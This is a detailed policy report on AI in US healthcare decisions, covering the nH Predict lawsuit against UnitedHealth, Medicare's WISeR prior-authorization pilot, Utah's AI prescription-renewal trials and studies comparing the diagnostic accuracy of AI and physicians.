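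The evidence that the court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over is also mostly about how people used the program. According to US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the company must produce documents on:

- how nH Predict works and whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- how much UnitedHealth expected to save on care after hospital stays by buying naviHealth
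- how it evaluated and paid the employees who recommend such care
- what its internal AI Review Board concluded about the program

But the court refused to order the release of nH Predict's source code, data and rules. Without them, the plaintiffs will find it harder to test the program's accuracy.

UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees, including doctors, helped issue the notices that end patients' coverage. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove that these people, though involved, did not really make the decisions.

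The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence in May. In August the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other members or whether nH Predict made the decisions. Members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans filed a similar lawsuit in Kentucky in December 2023, alleging that Humana used the same program to cut off care.

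### The 2024 Senate report

In October 2024, the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers denied care after hospital stays. One of its main findings was that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota cited this finding when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents.

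The insurance broker NFP summarized the report as finding that AI software had contributed to a surge in denials. The timing is consistent with that, but the software's effect is hard to separate from other changes. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's software and services together, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes soon afterward. A higher denial rate also does not show how many of the added denials were wrong, since some of the patients might have recovered just as well at home.

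The court has told UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to January 2017, more than two years before it says it started using nH Predict. If the company also changed its training, targets or bonuses when it introduced the program, those documents could help show how much of the increase came from management and how much from the program.

### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

In January 2026, CMS began testing AI in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. The pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS plans to run it through 2031.

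WISeR applied to 13 services in its first year, by EFF's count. They include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of neck bones, some knee surgery for arthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS chose services that it considered vulnerable to fraud or waste, and it excluded emergency care and anything else where delay would put patients at substantial risk. A request goes through these steps:

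1. The doctor's office sends the patient's notes to the technology company that reviews requests in its state, either directly or through Medicare's regular claims contractor.
2. The company compares the notes with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. Its AI can approve a request without any person looking at it.
3. If the company intends to deny the request, a clinician with relevant expertise must review it first.
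4. The company is supposed to answer within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient.
5. After a denial, the doctor can send the request again as many times as necessary and can ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company.
6. The doctor can also provide the service anyway and send Medicare a claim. If Medicare refuses to pay, the doctor or patient can appeal.

Prior authorization under WISeR is technically voluntary, but doctors who skip it risk not getting paid for work they have already done. If a doctor provides the service and bills Medicare without it, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays, which CMS says can take weeks or months.

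WISeR already divides decisions the way the insurers' pledge does. AI can approve coverage on its own but cannot deny it without a person. Someone who objects only to denials by AI might accept this arrangement in principle, but EFF worries that clinicians will tend to follow the AI's recommendation.

### How the WISeR companies earn money

CMS pays each company a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The regional contractors that normally handle Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews instead, according to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. EFF put the companies' share at up to 20%, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. In simplified form, the payment for one denial is

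payment = share × average past payment for the service × (1 − usual denial rate) × quality adjustment

The usual denial rate is the share of such claims that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary before the pilot. CMS subtracts it so companies don't earn money for savings that would have happened anyway.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Medicare used to pay an average of $1,000 for a service and refused 3% of claims for it. Denying a request for the service would then count as $970 in savings. With a 20% share, the company would earn $194 from the denial, or about $175 if a poor quality score cut its pay by 10%. It would earn nothing for approving the request.

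CMS has several safeguards against wrong denials. A company loses its payment for a denial if the doctor later gets the request approved or wins an appeal. CMS pays only once for repeated denials of the same service to the same patient within 120 days, and the company must cover the cost of reviewing each resubmitted request. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company that makes too many mistakes.

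The money-back rule works only if someone contests the denial. Suppose the company in the example wrongly denies ten requests and only one doctor contests the decision. The company loses $194 and keeps $1,746. When no one contests a denial, audits are the main protection, but EFF found in CMS records that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A company may worry more about losing the whole contract, especially if CMS shows it is willing to end one.

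### WISeR's first months

The launch went badly. According to EFF, the Ohio company, Innovaccer, told CMS about a month beforehand that its software was incomplete and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. CMS still started on time. The table combines problems from CMS's letters, which Hanson describes, with findings from EFF's records. The American College of Radiology's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* lists the companies.

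| State | Company | Problems in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | CMS learned in February that it had sent no decision letters |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases lacked decision letters on February 6, some after 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal missed its extended February 5 deadline |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No warning letter in the released records |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No warning letter in the released records |
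| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete decision letters; more denials than approvals |

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. Hanson points out that the letters do not show that patients lost care they needed.

CMS and its critics also disagree about how long decisions take. CMS told members of Congress that early data showed the companies deciding within one to three days. In a June letter, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) objected that this figure seems to include only the companies' review time. A doctor also has to wait for a tracking number before sending Medicare the claim.

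Hospitals measured the whole wait and reported much longer times. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Sen. Cantwell's office includes figures from the University of Washington's medical system, where responses took 15 to 20 days on average in April and almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections. Cantwell opposes WISeR, and the figures cover the months when the companies were still fixing their systems. But even with every decision made within three days, a patient could wait weeks if the answer didn't reach the doctor promptly.

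### WISeR's approval rates

In Texas, the company initially approved about 62 of every 100 requests. Physicians reviewed the other 38 and approved 22 of them, raising the approval rate to 84%. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* takes these figures from the *Washington Post* and warns that they cover a short period in one state.

The system is supposed to send doubtful requests to a person, so those 22 cases shouldn't be counted as mistakes by the AI. But they show why it matters who makes the denials. If Medicare had treated every request that wasn't initially approved as a denial, it would have refused 38% of requests rather than 16%.

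Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. WISeR's approval rate is lower, which CMS would expect even from fair reviews because it chose services for WISeR that it suspected were overused. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office in charge of the pilot, also expected some differences at the start, and Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what to send.

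EFF found that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months. The number of patients affected may be smaller, because doctors can resubmit a request.

### WISeR's effect on care

The best evidence on WISeR's effects comes from a study by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 through June 2026. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected from trends elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services was almost 20% lower.

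*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that the study found no significant change in services that WISeR did not cover. This makes it less likely that patients in those states were getting less care of every kind. Levin-Scherz also notes that the records include people who are not on Medicare. If WISeR did not affect them, the drop among traditional Medicare patients was larger than 15%. For example, if half of the injections normally went to traditional Medicare patients (an invented share), the drop among them would have been about 30%.

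The drop was largest in the first three months and smaller in the next three. It may have shrunk because doctors learned how to get approval or because some patients received delayed treatment. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

The study also cannot show how much of the drop was due to AI, because WISeR introduced prior authorization, AI review and a new way of paying reviewers at the same time. Older Medicare programs suggest that prior authorization can reduce care by itself. After Medicare began requiring it for certain outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, its half-yearly spending on five of them fell 31%, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023, according to CMS. Medicare did not pay reviewers a share of the savings in that program.

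An evaluation of another older program, for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is reassuring about prior authorization in general, but pain treatments are very different from ambulance rides. A patient who waits a month for an injection may suffer a great deal without being counted in any of those figures.

WISeR's future depends partly on Congress. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a repeal (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). But in June, a Republican-led House committee had approved a spending bill that would have cut off WISeR's funding. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11, according to Hanson. The next spending bill could end the pilot.

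### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

When few people appeal, a high share of successful appeals doesn't show that most denials are wrong, though critics often cite it as evidence that they are. In the Lokken lawsuit, for example, the plaintiffs argued that nH Predict had an error rate of about 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed.

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the denials, and 80 of the appeals succeed. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The reversal rate is 80%. If each reversal means that the denial was wrong, and each failed appeal means that it was right, there were 80 wrong denials among the 100 that patients appealed. But nobody has checked the other 900. The error rate for all denials is

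error rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Here *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal (10%), *r* is the share of appeals that succeed (80%), and *u* is the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The result depends almost entirely on *u*:

| Wrong among the 900 unappealed denials | Wrong among all 1,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 8% |
| 10% | 170 | 17% |
| 40% | 440 | 44% |
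| 80% | 800 | 80% |
| 100% | 980 | 98% |

If 80% of appealed denials are reversed, the error rate among all denials could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. It would be 80% only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones.

Appealed denials probably aren't typical of all denials. Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the error rate among all denials lower than the reversal rate on appeal. But many people with strong cases never appeal because they are too ill, don't know that they can, or have no one to help them, so an insurer can't assume that a patient who didn't appeal agreed with the denial.

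A reversal also doesn't always mean the reviewer made a mistake. If a doctor forgets to mention six weeks of physical therapy and adds it on appeal, the insurer may have been right both to deny the first request and to approve the second. An appeal can also fail even though the patient needed the care. Differences between companies are hard to interpret for the same reasons. InsuranceNewsNet reports that some insurers reverse denials almost twice as often as others, but this could reflect who appeals as well as how carefully each insurer decides.

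A better method is to have independent clinicians review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about 5 percentage points, apart from any mistakes by the clinicians. CMS's audits of the WISeR companies could provide such a rate if the auditors choose cases at random. To judge the AI, they would also need a sample of denials that people made without it, because human reviewers make mistakes too.

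### The incentive or the machine

Much of the criticism of AI in coverage decisions would also apply to people with the same incentives. Kevin Mehta, a health technology consultant, told Think Global Health that WISeR has a "structurally biased compensation design". A company that earns money from denials could hire strict doctors, ask for unnecessary paperwork or answer slowly, all without AI. The same incentive may explain the low confidence in insurers that Pew found.

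Other objections are about the AI itself. It can repeat one mistake across thousands of patients, it may treat some groups unfairly, and the patient and the reviewer may be unable to see why it recommended a denial. Those problems would remain even if a nonprofit with no interest in saving money ran the system.

Insurers and Medicare officials answer both kinds of objection by pointing to the clinician who reviews each denial. But that clinician works for or with a company that may gain from the denial, and sees the case after the AI has declined to approve it. The review protects patients only if the clinician is willing and able to disagree.

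WISeR could help separate the effect of the payment incentive from the effect of the AI if CMS changed one at a time. CMS could pay some of the companies a fixed fee per request without changing their software. If those companies then denied fewer requests than the others, the payment system would be the likely reason. To test the AI, CMS could have clinicians decide some requests without seeing the AI's recommendation and compare their decisions with the usual ones. A critic concerned mainly about the incentive might accept AI under a fixed fee, but someone who distrusts the AI itself would still want to see the results of the second test.

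## Should a clinician always make the final medical decision?

Insurers and Medicare officials say a clinician will make every denial, but people disagree more openly about who should make medical decisions. Some want no AI in diagnosis or treatment. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, wants AI to advise and a clinician to decide. Several companies want AI to make some routine decisions alone. In January 2026, Utah began a trial that is meant to progress in stages to AI renewing prescriptions alone.

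### Keeping AI out of diagnosis and treatment

Patients seem to hold this view more often than medical organizations do. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 63% of 1,000 adults polled in May 2026 said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. Some of them might still let AI advise the provider. Even the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which called for the state to suspend its trial, offered in the same letter to explore safe ways of using AI in medicine.

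The case for a complete ban starts with the problems a doctor may notice that a program would miss. Suppose a woman tells her doctor of ten years that she has stopped hiking. The doctor knows how much she loved it and asks why, and she says she gets short of breath on hills. A program that asks standard questions could easily miss this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the state's trial, acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a text chat does not directly reproduce a clinician's ability to observe how a patient behaves.

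Privacy matters for the same reason. About half of Pew's respondents expect AI to make health information less private. A patient who fears a company will keep what he says about his drinking may not mention it, and his diagnosis may be worse as a result, even if the AI is accurate and no data leaks.

People who want a ban can also argue that AI advice always influences the doctor's decision, because a doctor who has seen the AI's suggestion can't forget it and may stop looking for other explanations.

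But many patients have no long relationship with a doctor to protect. The Utah office cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults lack a primary care provider. A ban would also leave undiagnosed any illness that AI would catch but a doctor would miss. The argument for a ban is most convincing for conditions such as depression or chronic pain, where the diagnosis depends heavily on what the patient says, and less convincing for reading an X-ray.

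### AI advises and a clinician decides

The AMA says "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to stress that software should support physicians' judgment and not replace it. Its CEO, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, because medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability".

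A doctor may know something the AI does not, such as that a patient lives alone and often forgets pills. The doctor could also lose their license, which is a reason to be careful, and the patient knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. Letting the doctor use AI but make the final decision, rather than banning AI, means the patient can benefit when it notices something the doctor overlooked.

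The main drawback of having a doctor make every final decision is the time it takes. If checking a renewal takes two minutes, a doctor can check only 30 an hour, however fast the AI is. Doctors could shorten the checks, but a very short check may not catch many errors.

The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It found that 81% use AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. The average number of uses per physician rose from 1.1 to 2.3.

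Most of this use has little to do with the final medical decision. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* reports that physicians most often use AI to write up care and summarize medical research. The share using it to summarize research and standards of care reached 39%, up 26 points from the previous survey. A doctor who uses AI only to take notes counts toward the 81%, so that figure doesn't show that most physicians want its advice on diagnoses.

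Nearly half of physicians surveyed said they would rarely or never want patients to have AI interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*.

### Letting AI act alone on some tasks

Supporters of this view cite the shortage of doctors. Doctronic, the company in Utah's trial, points out that all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that some rural counties have none. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, envisions AI handling enough routine work for each doctor to manage thousands more patients, Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Luis Wenus, who runs the AI company Nolla Health, says AI will matter most when it helps people get care they would otherwise go without.

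Delays can hurt people because some patients stop taking a medicine when their prescription runs out. Doctronic's other chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. He attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription. That would be at most 37,500 deaths, and AI renewals could prevent only some of them, because his examples of those difficulties include being unable to afford the medicine.

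Supporters also compare AI with the care patients actually get. The Utah office notes that a doctor covering for a colleague often approves a queue of prescription renewals without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. If AI does such a task as well as people, requiring a doctor adds cost and delay without making the patient safer.

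Patients need more help when doctors are scarce, but changes other than AI could provide some of it. Utah has already let nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others prescribe more. An AMA article that Doctronic cites in its proposal says physicians could save two hours a day through annual prescription refills. A patient whose prescription covers a full year has less need for an AI to renew it.

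Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes state laws to license medical AI, says resistance comes mainly from health workers' fears about their jobs. Those fears may explain some of it, but AI companies also have money at stake, and neither motive is evidence of whether AI renewals are safe.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, takes a position between the AMA's and Doctronic's. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he thinks AI should have to meet standards like those for human doctors, who train and take tests for years before they get a license.

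### How Utah's AI renews a prescription

Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but a 2024 law lets the state set aside particular rules for a limited time so that a company can test AI. The state and Doctronic signed a 12-month contract in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026), and the service opened to patients the following January.

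The original list had 192 drugs, including birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. It leaves out injections and controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people may abuse them). The AI can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug or change a dose.

A renewal goes through these steps:

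1. The patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside company.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI checks that the name matches.
3. The AI looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests.
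5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. If they don't, or if the case is complicated, it passes the patient to a physician.
6. The pharmacy receives the prescription with a label showing that it came from AI. A pharmacist with doubts can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, and a patient can ask for a physician at any point. The agreement reduces physicians' checks in three phases:

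| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterward |

Only phase 1 is human review in Pew's sense. In phase 2 a physician still looks at every case, but the patient may already have taken the pills by then, so the AI is acting alone from phase 2 onward.

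The state later made it harder to leave phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. The trial was still in phase 1 in the summer of 2026. Its first term ran to October, and the state can extend it up to two times, by 12 months each.

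### Objections to the Utah trial

The medical licensing board learned about the trial only after it started. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a clinician must consider each time whether the drug still works, whether the dose is right and whether anything new makes it dangerous. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, their situation has often changed. He cited blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

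The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. The physician's checks address the board's concern only for phase 1.

In May, the office proposed several changes that partly matched the board's position. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the office wanted the AI to ask about signs of bleeding before every renewal. It also wanted a physician to see the patient after about 90 days, then review the case twice a year.

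Critics also object that the AI doesn't see the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but not blood tests or doctors' notes. For example, a man with diabetes might not know that his kidneys have weakened, which can make his usual dose of metformin unsafe. The kidney problem would show up in a recent blood test, which his pharmacy records don't include.

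The office answered that the list leaves out drugs that need routine lab tests. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. In its own memo, the office says kidney tests are relevant for metformin and proposes requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone.

The office considered allowing renewals only for patients who shared their records or had a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician. It decided that Doctronic should recommend these steps but not require them, partly to protect access for people without a regular doctor. But those people could have had the free visit, so the stricter rule would mainly have excluded patients who declined the visit.

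### Results from the first five months

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. In the other 28% of cases, the AI passed the patient to a physician, who considered this too cautious 31% of the time.

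For every 1,000 requests, that works out to roughly:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician found this too cautious | 87 |

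Acting alone, the AI would have sent out the 22 renewals that neither physician approved. Some may have been harmless, since the physicians were asking for more information and had not necessarily found a danger.

The 97% agreement rate is somewhat biased in the AI's favor. A second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. A second physician might also have questioned some of the 655 recommendations that the first approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic. Utah has started an independent review.

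In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, State of Utah officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That suggests the AI agrees with physicians about as often as another physician would, although two physicians can agree and both be wrong.

After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is good news, but a small trial can easily miss a rare harm. If *n* patients use the service and none is seriously harmed, the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably likely (at the 95% confidence level) comes from

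(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

With 250 patients, *p* is 1.2%. With the 1,250 patients in phases 1 and 2, it is 0.24%. At that rate, a million users of such a service would suffer 2,400 serious harms. The true rate could be far lower, and renewals by doctors also cause some harm, but a trial of this size cannot show whether the service or doctors are safer.

Oskowitz said Doctronic can adjust the AI to approve more renewals, since it was often too cautious. That would save physicians' time but might also let more unsuitable renewals through, so the results from the cautious version would not fully apply to the adjusted one.

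The state also said it did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. It planned to measure most of them in later phases, so the trial has not yet shown that AI renewals help people who would otherwise run out of medicine.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in the journal *JAMA Health Forum*, described the trial as a measured step with meaningful safeguards. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, said most of the drugs are low risk but warned of scope creep. She said she has often seen people approve one use of AI and soon end up with much more of it than they intended.

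Utah has already expanded its program to a second company, Legion Health, which can renew some psychiatric drugs under stricter terms. Physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's results would not meet the first standard, even by the more generous 97% measure.

In September, Nolla Health began a trial in which AI goes beyond renewals for the first time, prescribing acne creams and gels to adults. It works from photos of the patient's face and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla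 says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations.

A wrong acne cream usually does little harm, so acne is a sensible condition for testing AI that chooses treatments. But success with acne would be weak evidence that AI can safely choose a first treatment for heart disease.

### Openness to AI refills by income

AI renewals could help poorer patients most, because they may struggle to pay for a visit or take time off work. But Pew found that lower-income adults are less open to AI ordering refills (59%) than upper-income adults (86%). If the same pattern holds in Utah, the trial may attract mainly people who already have good access to a doctor.

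Pew's figures probably overstate support for what Utah is testing. Pew asked about ordering refills from a pharmacy, which can mean requesting pills a doctor has already authorized, while Doctronic's AI decides whether the patient should keep taking the drug. The figures also include people who want a human to make the final decision, which Doctronic's patients would no longer get from phase 2 onward.

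For lower-income adults who fear that AI will replace their doctor, a free visit with a physician might be more reassuring than a more accurate AI.

### Who answers for a mistake?

A doctor who harms a patient may have to pay compensation, may lose their license and can be asked to explain what happened. AI can't pay compensation or lose a license, so some person or company has to take responsibility for its mistakes.

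When AI advises and a doctor decides, the doctor is the person most likely to be held liable for a mistake. US malpractice law generally requires doctors to act as a reasonably careful doctor would, and blindly following bad advice from software would usually fall short of that standard. The hospital or the developer might share liability, but Mello said courts have not settled such questions, mostly because few cases have reached them. In the AMA's survey, clear liability rules ranked first among the regulatory steps that would build physicians' trust in AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026).

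When AI acts alone, no doctor has made the decision, so the company that runs it is the obvious party to hold responsible. But Doctronic's terms of service at first stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Utah office called for Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the limit. Utah now bars companies in its trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money for claims.

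Utah also requires a licensed physician's name on every prescription, even when the AI acts alone, and the office describes this physician as accountable. But in the Doctronic agreement, the state promised not to discipline physicians under several licensing rules merely for being the named prescriber, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. The threat of losing a license is an important part of the AMA's case for a human decision, and it is much weaker here, though an injured patient can still sue.

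Supporters of letting AI act alone can reply that the state has a stronger tool than revoking a doctor's license, which stops only one doctor. It can end a company's agreement, which stops its AI for every patient in the trial. Engineers can also correct a mistake for everyone at once, but the mistake may affect thousands of patients before anyone notices it.

The hardest case is when a doctor overrides correct AI advice. Suppose AI marks a spot on a lung scan as probable cancer, the radiologist decides it is an old scar, and a year later the patient has advanced cancer. The radiologist was wrong but not necessarily negligent, because negligence depends on whether the decision was reasonable at the time. Still, the patient's lawyer can show the jury a record of the AI's correct reading.

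A radiologist who expects this may follow the AI despite having doubts, or order extra tests for protection. Either response would weaken the AMA's arrangement, which relies on doctors being free to disagree. Doctors could partly protect themselves by recording why they overrode the AI. But the more accurate AI becomes, the better those reasons will have to be, and courts may eventually treat ignoring a reliable AI as negligence.

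### The facts in dispute

People disagree partly about values, such as how much a relationship with a doctor is worth. But they also make different assumptions about facts that researchers could check:

- **Do clinicians catch AI's mistakes?** The AMA's position depends on it. If doctors approve nearly everything, or often override advice that was correct, their final say adds cost without much safety.
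- **Is AI acting alone safer than the care it replaces?** For renewals, the alternative may be a careful visit, a hurried approval or no medicine at all. Utah would need to compare its patients with similar people who renew in the usual ways.
- **Does AI reach people who would otherwise go without care?** If most users already have a doctor, the shortage of doctors is a weaker reason to let AI act alone.
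- **Do patients tell their doctors less when AI is involved?** If they do, the case for keeping it out of diagnosis is stronger. But AI that takes notes might also give doctors more time to listen.

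## Does human review catch AI's mistakes?

Human review catches some of AI's mistakes, but clinicians often accept wrong advice from AI, and they also overrule correct advice. Many of Pew's respondents would accept AI only if a person makes the final decision. How much safer this makes patients depends on how accurate the AI is alone, how accurate clinicians are when they use it, and what they do when it is wrong. Doctors who use AI can be more accurate than doctors who don't, but still less accurate than the AI alone.

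### How accurate AI is alone

The strongest comparison of AI and physicians on real cases comes from a Boston emergency room. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the records of 76 randomly selected patients to o1, an OpenAI model, and to two experienced physicians. Each listed likely diagnoses at three stages of the patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from AI. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

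| Stage | AI | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First seen by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the AI was right for 51 patients and the better physician for 42. By the time of admission, its lead had shrunk to two patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

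Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, said the AI "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But the AI and the two physicians worked only from text, written by staff who had already talked to the patient and decided what to record. A doctor in the room can also see that a patient is pale or struggling to breathe.

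AI's advantage is less clear when it has to question patients itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 98 patients chatted by text with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care visit. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who compared the lists without knowing their source rated AMIE's and the doctors' as similar in quality, but they rated the doctors' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and better value for money.

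That comparison has two weaknesses. The clinic sent the doctors AMIE's conversation before the visit, so their diagnoses were not fully independent of it. And no test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so the "right answer" was largely a clinician's judgment.

AMIE did better in prepared scenarios. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), a version that talks to patients by video put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for primary care physicians. The video version may be better than the text version, but prepared scenarios are also easier than most real visits because each has one correct answer and a patient who knows what to say.

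Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system, tested 21 AI models on every stage of a case. The models were good at reaching a final diagnosis but poor at the early, open-ended reasoning before it, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026). This is compatible with the Boston result, where AI had its largest lead at triage, because o1 was also least accurate at that stage and the physicians found it even harder.

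OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and newer models have since replaced it, so the Boston figures probably understate what AI can now do with a written record.

### How accurate clinicians are with AI

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested physicians on written cases and found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many researchers in 2024 expected a doctor with AI to do better than either one alone.

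One explanation was that the physicians had not learned to use the tool well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 for working with a doctor, described in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The doctor and the AI each analyze the case, then the AI lists where they agree and disagree and criticizes each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians tried it on the same kind of written cases. They scored 75% with ordinary resources, 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% if they saw it after giving their own. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that saw its analysis.

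Better design thus closed most of the gap. But the trial found no evidence that the physicians made the AI's answers more accurate, and it was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

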